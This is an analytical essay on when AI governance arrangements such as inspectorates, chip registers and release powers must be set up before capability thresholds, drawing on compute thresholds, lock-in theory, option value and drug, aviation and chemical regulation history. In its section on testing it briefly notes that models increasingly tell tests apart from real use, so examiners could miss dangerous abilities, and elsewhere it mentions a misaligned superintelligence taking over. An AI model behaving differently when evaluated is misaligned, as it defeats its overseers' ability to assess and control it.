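# Which AI governance arrangements must exist before capability thresholds are crossed

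## Capability thresholds and why timing matters

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A large part of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers increasingly tie their rules for these models to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards should take effect. One such threshold is the ability to help substantially in building a biological weapon.

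Some safeguards can begin on the day a model reaches a threshold. Others depend on an arrangement (an institution, a verification regime or a legal power over AI) that has to be set up first. The lead time, from the decision to create an arrangement to the day it works, can vary greatly. An institution such as an inspectorate has to recruit people who can go into AI companies and understand the models they examine. A verification regime such as a chip register, which records where advanced AI chips are and who holds them, should start before the chips disperse, because reconstructing their whereabouts years later may be impossible. A legal power such as a regulator's authority to block a model's release might take only a statute and an official willing to use it, but it is worth little after the developer has put the model online for anyone to download.

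Some proposals need several arrangements at once. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems, and access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part. The overseers, permits and chip controls would all have to be working before the training run they govern.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

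A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. The model weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model.

Training is the search for good values for the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, divides it into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. Finally, the developer adds software around the model,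 such as filters, memory, a web browser and tools for acting on a computer. Engineers call much of this software scaffolding, and a model that uses it to pursue goals is an AI agent.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) of them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database, puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

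Inference, which means running a model after training, used to matter less for governance because a model's ability was more or less fixed once training ended. Reasoning models changed this because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computing power someone uses to run them and which tools are connected to them.

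### Compute, company size and tested ability

Lawmakers care about ability, but ability is hard to measure, so they have mostly started from training compute, which is easier to count. The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk and attaches extra obligations to them. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case, as Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* explains. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 (2025) uses the same figure.

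There is a good case for basing thresholds on training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, describes training compute as correlated with capability and risk, measurable early by developers, and verifiable by outsiders. Developers also have to plan large training runs, so a regulator can learn of one before the model exists.

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by Epoch AI staff with policy writers from Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU legislators drafted the Act, and that more compute fairly reliably meant a stronger model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that scored 77 percent at its high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o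 scored 48 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the added reasoning training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

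Developers can also get more ability from less counted compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", and the usual counting rules include only the student's own training. Inference is not counted at all. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, UK and former US federal regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if it can reason at length and try many answers.

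Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slow end of this wide range, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below a 10^25 threshold in about two years, and at the fast end it would do so in about seven months. The same trend weakens chip tracking, because monitoring large clusters helps only while dangerous models need large clusters. Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI had already counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

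Compute can still identify which models deserve a closer look, and expert opinion roughly supports using it this way. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but they split on using it even to flag models for scrutiny. On a scale from −2 to 2, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on this question and everyone else averaged 0.79.

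Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their trigger could be a certain amount of annual spending on AI research or compute, and they estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. This approach avoids arguments over whether to count the compute used in failed training runs or by one model to generate data for another. It also covers conduct that a model's properties would not reveal, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets. SB 53 combines the two approaches. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and adds requirements for those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

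Company size is a poor measure of danger. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory with rich investors, a powerful model and nothing to sell yet. A spending threshold would catch that laboratory but could miss a small company that distills someone else's model. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which the fine-tuning step reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting pre-training. Either threshold would also cover a large company whose models are harmless.

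Only testing measures ability directly. An examiner gives the model tasks that a weapon-builder or a hacker would need to complete, and sees how far it gets. But the tests are not very good. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in real use: many tests cover a narrow set of tasks, and some of their questions have leaked into training data. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so an examiner could miss a dangerous ability. Defining such an ability in a statute is hard too. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

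Test results also arrive last. A regulator can know a company's size years ahead and a training run's compute before the run starts, but can test an ability only once there is a model to test. By then, someone could steal or publish the weights. Regulators therefore cannot wait for test results before starting on an arrangement that takes two years to set up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The general problem predates frontier AI. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, which omits a few words. In the fuller quotation in Croy's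 *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (1996), Collingridge also calls control difficult and "not rarely impossible".

Technologies become harder to control as they spread, partly for political reasons. People and institutions adapt to the technology, and groups with a stake in it form and resist change. AI is well into this stage. Bengio and colleagues counted almost a billion users by early 2026 and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

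Regulating early still carries risks, however. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this timing problem an "evidence dilemma" and add that a rule made too early can itself become entrenched, even if it does not work. The 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act is a mild example. It was a sensible proxy for capability when legislators chose it, but a change in training methods made it a worse one within a few years.

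The dilemma is false in its extreme form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points to successes with car pollution, aviation and even nuclear power. But in most of these cases, regulators understood how the harm came about, or a few competent organizations ran the dangerous facilities. The article finds control harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology's abilities are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI looks like a hard case on all of these counts, although the small number of companies at the frontier helps.

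According to the article, regulation that lags can succeed by catching up later, but only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Some steps in AI are irreversible. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, after its release.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep options open, prefer choices they could later correct, and make systems less sensitive to error. He did not think better prediction was the answer. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma tend to neglect much of the rest of his work. Ball and Ramakrishnan address the early half of the dilemma, when harms are still hard to foresee. For now, they argue, the chief task of frontier regulation is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Lawmakers can set up that kind of arrangement without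 knowing the harms in advance.

### Abilities cross at different times

The dilemma would be easier to manage if AI became dangerous on one date. It does not, because its abilities are uneven.

AI has already surpassed the experts in parts of mathematics. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for school students. In 2026, AI systems settled research problems that had been open for decades. Bengio and colleagues listed problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do, but their evidence ends in December 2025 and that assessment is now out of date.

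AI hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic developed and gave only a restricted release. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks. The company reports that defenders are now limited by how fast they can patch flaws, rather than by how fast they can find them.

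The threshold for help with biological weapons is harder to identify. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice, though nobody had shown that they would. Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to assess how much practical obstacles, as opposed to missing knowledge, still hold novices back. There may be no visible moment when a model crosses this kind of threshold, only a period in which developers can no longer say with confidence that their models are below it.

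The sharpest dispute is over automating AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their own successors. There is strong evidence that AI can carry out well-specified experiments. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a piece of training code. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. In another trial, agents working on an open problem in AI safety recovered 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered about 23 percent in a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

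In mid-2026, Anthropic still found a large gap between its models and people in choosing what to work on. This choice could be seen as the most important part of research, but Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so automating the rest of the work would speed up progress a great deal even if people kept choosing the goals. That seems right, but it does not establish how large the effect would be, and leading developers have since given conflicting accounts of how much AI has sped up their own progress.

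Even for a single ability, "before the threshold" can mean before any company has it, before customers can buy it, or before anyone can download it. What must already exist therefore depends on the risk. A rule on releasing models that are good at hacking comes too late for the first such model, but it could still govern how widely the ability spreads. The main effects of automated research, by contrast, would begin inside the companies before any release, so a power to block releases would do little, and inspectors would need to be inside already.

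## How to judge whether an arrangement can wait

Governments cannot build every arrangement at once. Legislative time is short, and few people know enough about frontier models to inspect them. Someone choosing what to build first can ask five questions about each candidate, in this order:

1. How long is the lead time, compared with the time left?
2. If the arrangement comes late, can anyone restore what the delay cost?
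3. Who could veto the arrangement later?
4. Could advanced AI help build it later?
5. What does a mistaken early version cost?

How much harm a delay could do depends on lead time and reversibility. Vetoes lengthen the lead time by making the arrangement harder to build later, and AI assistance shortens it. The harm a mistake could do is the main reason to hold back when everything else favors starting now.

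### Lead time and time left

Nobody knows when a threshold will arrive, so a government that expects one in three years and needs two years to build an arrangement cannot count on having a year to spare. Suppose an inspectorate takes two years to set up and the threshold is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four. If the government starts today, the inspectorate has an even chance of being ready in time. If the government first spends a year gathering evidence, the chance falls to one in four.

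Lead time is counted from the decision to act, but debate before that decision also uses up the time left before the threshold. The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019, as Stix (2021) recounts in *Foundations for the Future*. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 still did not provide for a single supervisory agency.

If a model has already crossed a threshold, as has happened with hacking, the time left to set up an arrangement lasts until the next deadline, such as the day anyone can download an equally capable model.

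The time left could also shrink faster than governments are used to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Legislatures and treaty negotiations would not speed up tenfold to match. At that pace, a two-year lead time would span as much technical change as twenty ordinary years. Even with a quarter of that speed-up, it would span as much as five.

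### Reversibility

A late arrangement does little harm if people can repair what went wrong in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and how far they could reverse it if they tried. A government that introduces incident reports a year late loses a year of reports, but it may recover some of them if the companies kept their logs. Released model weights are at the irreversible extreme because nobody can recall them.

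Most cases fall in between. People could still change course, but doing so gets harder each year. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. The extreme case is lock-in, when changing the earlier choice has become very hard or impossible.

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that did not jam and had more sensible keyboards. Then typists began to touch-type, and they learned on the Remington layout.

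By the mid-1890s QWERTY had won, which David attributes to machines and skills depending on each other. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew, so the system became cheaper to use as it grew. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because rearranging keys was cheap and retraining typists was expensive.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a general model of this process. Each technology in the model has increasing returns, which means that it improves as more people adopt it. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but after a hundred adoptions A would be worth 20 and B 34. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on, so B never gets the adoptions it needs to pull ahead. Arthur finds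 that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo this.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates why timing matters with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles at a level that nobody could have predicted and that depends mostly on the early draws. By analogy, a regulator who wants to change an outcome should act early, when a small intervention can still have a large effect.

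Not every choice works like this. Pierson takes from Arthur a list of four conditions that produce increasing returns:

- Setting up costs a lot, so people want to keep using what they have paid for.
- People get better at using a system with practice.
- Each user benefits when others make the same choice.
- People try to back the likely winner, which helps it to win.

A method for reporting training compute could meet all four once companies have built software around it and several governments have adopted it. A one-off request for information would meet almost none.

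The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that many famous examples of lock-in are weak. They point out that an early choice can last without doing any harm, or can last and turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They count a lasting choice as a market failure only if people could have recognized a better option and switched to it for less than the switch was worth. They find this very hard to establish.

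*Path Dependence* (1998) makes a strong factual case. It traces most claims for the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's supposedly superior rival, to August Dvorak himself. Dvorak supervised the US Navy study behind the claim that retraining paid for itself within ten days, and several other studies found that his keyboard had little or no advantage. The Betamax video format had a two-year head start on VHS but lost because VHS tapes ran longer. *Path Dependence* also objects that Arthur's example leaves out anyone with a reason to fix the problem. If a company owned technology B, it could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money later. David disputed the paper's account of the keyboard in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), but a policy should not rest on the keyboard story.

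The theory of lock-in holds up better in law and government than in consumer markets. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets can escape lock-in because entrepreneurs profit by moving people to something better. They concede that law has no complete equivalent, since nobody can patent a better statute and get rich by selling it, so they are less confident that law escapes lock-in. They still cite a counterexample, Kobayashi and Ribstein's study of state laws on limited liability companies. States converged on similar provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Lock-in in law therefore needs to be checked for in each case.

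Their objection also does not cover mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. These may not count against markets, but they can still do permanent damage. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable choices applies to them, even if those choices cost a little more.

### Later vetoes

Pierson argues that changing course is usually harder in politics than in business. A badly run agency rarely loses customers to a competitor. Voters and officials struggle to tell whether a policy is working, and politicians care most about results before the next election. For example, in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

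Lawmakers also deliberately make institutions hard to change, to bind their successors and sometimes themselves. The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and amending the US Constitution takes several supermajorities. Because such rules protect whatever already exists, an arrangement that opponents could easily block one year can be nearly impossible to abolish a few years after it is created.

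Waiting can also increase the number of groups able to block an arrangement. Pierson describes how groups that hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favor, so that a small advantage widens over time. A legislature considering compulsory testing before a model's release may need to overcome the objections of only a few developers today. In three years, it might also face government departments that depend on those developers' models and thousands of businesses that have built products on them. To assess this risk, one can list who would lose from the arrangement at that later date and identify which of them could stop it. The risk is small for a reporting form that an agency can issue on its own authority, but large for a treaty that needs the signature of whichever country is ahead.

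Later vetoes are not always stronger. Pierson's own counterexample is Britain's shift to the metric system, which the government could order because switching costs were fairly low and people mainly needed to switch together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that people respond both to what AI has done and to what they expect it to do. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a failure bring it about. If people expect a model to cross a threshold, that expectation could set off mass mobilization and abrupt political change before any model does so, and opposition that looks solid today could collapse.

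This could well happen, but nobody can choose when, so it is a better reason to have a draft ready than to postpone the work. Stix observes that governments facing sudden change have often used the institutions and legal texts they already had, because this is quicker than creating new ones. The institutions and texts in place when a scare happens will therefore shape the response to it.

### Help from more advanced AI

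MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is the only thing worth working on now and everything else can wait. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take over, making other preparations irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the remaining problems.

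MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some kinds of work can wait until AI improves. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drug candidates by hand today achieves little. Similarly, a regulator that expects thousands of incident reports could wait for better models to write the software that sorts them. But waiting fails under several conditions, each of which applies to some arrangement for governing AI.

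One reason not to wait is that the problem may arrive before AI that can solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could later use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. Hacking is a less extreme example. With Mythos Preview, help for defenders arrived at the same time as the danger, but patching remained the bottleneck. A better model might write patches faster, but hospitals and power companies would still have to install them, so an arrangement for rapid patching could not wait for more capable AI.

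Waiting can remove the means of solving a problem. AI researchers have influence now because companies need them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they could jointly refuse to work for employers that cross certain red lines. Most of this influence would vanish once AI automated their work. A law protecting researchers who refuse dangerous assignments would be much less useful after that point, even if a superintelligence drafted it well. Agreements to share power have a similar deadline, because the eventual winner has little reason to sign one afterward.

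Early rules can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years effectively unchanged. The compute thresholds in US law are a small test of whether early rules persist. California's SB 53 kept the figure from President Biden's executive order even though the order was no longer in force. The state's legislators may have had their own reasons for choosing that figure, and they made some duties depend on revenue as well. So the precedent seems to have had some influence, but it didn't stop legislators from correcting the rule.

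Finally, some delays have little to do with intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that treaties take years to negotiate and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Political terms last years, and people need time to learn. The inspectorate's two-year lead time, for example, might consist of nine months of technical preparation and fifteen months of passing a law, hiring staff and agreeing terms of access with companies. Even if AI did all the technical work instantly, the lead time would still be fifteen months.

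Deferring an arrangement also takes preparation. In March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, US and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. An agency that plans to rely on AI later should sort out procurement, security and staff training now. It also needs grounds for trusting the model, because asking a system to design its own oversight is a poor plan if nobody can yet tell whether the system is aligned.

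### The cost of a mistaken early version

The considerations so far mostly favor starting early, but an early arrangement can itself be impossible to undo. Stix warns that new AI institutions will be difficult to change, and that their design will constrain or speed up later government action. Besides making companies spend money on compliance, a mistaken rule can direct scarce inspectors to the wrong models and use up the political support that a better rule would have needed.

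How much harm a mistaken rule does depends heavily on the kind of law that contains it. A badly chosen compute threshold might last a year if an agency can amend it after a short consultation, but if it is in a treaty, every party may have to agree to change it. An expiry date also limits the damage, though it lets opponents end a good rule by blocking its renewal instead of having to repeal it.

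Economists have a theory for choices of this kind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness of uncertain value. They showed that when people may learn more later, preservation has an extra value because it leaves open a choice that development would permanently close. This value, now called quasi-option value or simply option value, exists even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

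Suppose a road is worth 10 if planners build it today and 9 if they build it next year. The forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The forest's average value is 9, so building today gives an expected gain of 1. If the planners wait a year for a survey, they can choose to build only if the forest proves worthless. They then gain 9 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.5. Waiting is better here because the planners can learn the forest's value before deciding.

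Option value favors whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may be either regulating or holding off, so people on both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Releasing a model's weights resembles cutting down the forest, which favors a temporary restriction. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applies the same reasoning to companies, which can often delay largely irreversible spending until they have better information. A government is in a similar position when it considers setting up an agency it cannot easily abolish, which favors holding off.

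Delay also gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. A government that wants to wait should be able to name the evidence it is waiting for and say when that evidence will arrive.

### A worked example

Suppose that acting now costs 1 and removes a danger completely. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real. If the government waits and the danger proves real, a late fix costs 2, provided it is still possible. If it is not, the loss is 20. Write *r* for the chance that the late fix remains possible. The expected cost of waiting is then

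0.3 × [2*r* + 20 × (1 − *r*)] = 6 − 5.4*r*.

Waiting is better than acting now only if its expected loss, 6 − 5.4*r*, is less than 1. This requires *r*, the probability that the government could fix the problem later, to be above 5/5.4, or about 93%. A government that is 90% sure it could do so should still act now, because the expected loss from waiting would be 1.14. The 93% threshold is high, given that the danger will probably turn out not to be real.

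Waiting helps only because the government learns in the meantime whether it needs the fix. If a late fix is certain to be possible, waiting costs 0.6 on average, because the government pays 2 only in the 30% of cases where it needs to. If it learned nothing, it would later have to choose between paying 2 for certain and accepting an expected loss of 6, both of which are worse than paying 1 today.

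Now add a cost for locking in a bad rule. If there is a 40% chance that the early version is badly designed, and a bad design costs 5 before anyone can remove it, the expected cost is 2. Acting now then costs 3 in total, and waiting is cheaper whenever the late fix has more than about a 56% chance of remaining possible. The answer moves quickly as this cost rises:

| Expected cost of locking in a bad rule | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a late fix is above |
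|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 0% |

Above 5, waiting is cheaper even if a late fix is certain to be impossible.

If lock-in does no harm, waiting is justified only when the chance of a late fix is at least 93% for a danger with a 30% chance of occurring, or 56% for one with a 10% chance. Waiting is always better if the chance of danger is below 5%. Once it exceeds 50%, acting early is always better, because waiting would lose more than 1 on average even if a late fix were guaranteed. If the possible loss is 200 instead of 20, a danger with a 30% chance requires a late fix to be more than 99% likely. For the worst dangers, people who disagree about almost everything else may therefore still agree to act early, unless they think the danger is very unlikely or the early rule very harmful.

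It is optimistic to assume that early action works completely. If the early arrangement has only a 50% chance of working, and failure leaves the government where it would have been had it waited, the chance of a late fix needed to justify waiting falls from 93% to 74%. Doubling the cost of acting early would have the same effect.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the example cannot supply them. It is more useful for comparing parts of a single proposal. A bill might require developers to keep records of their training runs and also set detailed technical conditions for a license. The record-keeping duty is cheap and easy to repeal, and nobody can recreate records that a company never kept. The license conditions are more likely to be wrong, and an agency could still write them later if it already had the power. Legislators who cannot agree on the whole bill could first pass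 the record-keeping duty and give an agency the power to set license conditions.

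## What earlier technologies show about rules made early and late

The result of the worked example depended heavily on *r*, the chance that a late fix is still possible. We can't determine *r* for AI from earlier technologies, but they give some idea of what keeps a late fix possible and how long one takes.

### Disasters that revived stalled bills

US drug law is the standard example of a rule that came late and worked. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug effective against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

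*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and they checked 20,000 sales slips in one establishment alone. With help from local officials, they accounted for all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. Selling a toxic drug was legal, so the FDA charged the company with misbranding. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

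A bill to replace the old drug law had by then been stuck in Congress for years. According to *Part II* of an official FDA history, the public outcry pushed it through, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. Manufacturers now had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The 1938 law came too late for Massengill's customers, but it was in place before thalidomide. The sedative was already sold in dozens of countries when an American company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, and the FDA identified 17 cases in the United States. Congress had passed the law in response to a poisonous solvent, but the power it created was general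 enough to block the sale of a drug that harmed unborn children.

The power hardly covered clinical trials. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Senator Estes Kefauver, whose own drug bill was losing momentum, took the thalidomide story to the press in July 1962, and Congress passed the bill in October. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Under the 1938 law, an application had taken effect after 60 days unless the FDA stepped in.

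Aviation followed a similar course. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a government report commissioned in 1955 had already called the need for better air traffic management critical, and President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan the improvements. In May 1957, Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. Two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, followed in spring 1958. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* dates the resulting law to August 23, 1958, and the start of the agency's operations to December 31, two and a half years after the Grand Canyon collision.

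In both cases, Congress acted only after a disaster worse than the ones people had grown used to. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 through 1955, though none between two large airliners. Before the sulfanilamide deaths, the FDA had exhibited legal products that included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly, but the drug bill still stalled.

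### Products already on the market

Late rules are hardest to apply to products already on sale. The 1962 drug law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes the review that followed. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of outside experts assessed manufacturers' evidence on about 3,400 formulations. The FDA then had to act on the panels' findings, often in court, and had finished 98 percent of the program by 1984. It concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Some patients had therefore been taking ineffective drugs for two decades after Congress outlawed them. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, describes an FDA list from 2006 with 17 items still pending.

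Regulation of industrial chemicals was less successful. Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971 and passed it in 1976. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes a long stalemate and several compromises before it passed. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and the Act let them stay there without testing. The EPA could order a company to test one only after finding that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or involved large quantities and substantial exposure. The agency therefore often needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require tests to find out.

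*Chemical Regulation* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that in more than three decades the EPA had required tests of about 200 chemicals and restricted five existing ones. A testing rule could take two to ten years. The agency spent ten years on a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, but a federal court threw out most of the rule in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence". As of 2009, the EPA had not completed another ban or restriction under the same power.

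The burden of proof probably explains more of the difference than the number of chemicals does. Drug companies had to supply evidence or lose their product, whereas chemical companies could wait for the EPA to make a case against them. The number of chemicals cannot be the full explanation, because the drug panels assessed 3,400 formulations in three years, while the EPA ordered tests of only 200 chemicals in thirty.

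Congress reformed the chemicals law in June 2016, though no single disaster prompted it. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* attributes the momentum for reform to state laws, which raised the prospect of a fragmented system and showed how dissatisfied people were with the federal one. By 2012, Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses. Under the new law, a company can manufacture a new chemical only after the EPA has made a finding on its risk, and the agency has deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals.

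The EPA has missed most of these deadlines. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency typically completed less than 10 percent of its new-chemical reviews within the 90 days allowed, and that the agency mainly blamed a shortage of staff and other resources. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 existing chemicals at some stage of evaluation or regulation. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that a court ordered the EPA to finish ten evaluations by December 31, 2026, 50 years after the original Toxic Substances Control Act.

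The 1976 Act came late, and it also locked in an early mistake. Five years of debate ended in a compromise that wrongly put the burden of proof on the regulator, and it stayed there for forty years. An AI law would repeat the error if it covered only future models, or if it required a regulator to prove a model dangerous before examining it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. If roughly a third of the drugs approved earlier did not work, excluding them would lower the earlier average only to about 31, so other causes must explain the rest of the fall. Critics blamed the cost of the required trials. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to the law, but patients could well have gone without useful drugs.

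### Ozone and the value of a draft

The ozone treaties are the best case for building an arrangement that can grow. Scientists warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Formal negotiations began in 1981. Governments first agreed in 1985 to share research and data, with no duty to cut anything (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016*, 2016). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited some CFCs and related gases.

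The Protocol can be changed by adjustment or amendment. An adjustment tightens the schedule for a chemical already on the list and takes effect automatically. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and takes effect only after enough governments ratify it. Governments therefore did not have to get the original limits right. They used both procedures within three years of signing, and in 1990 they also set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

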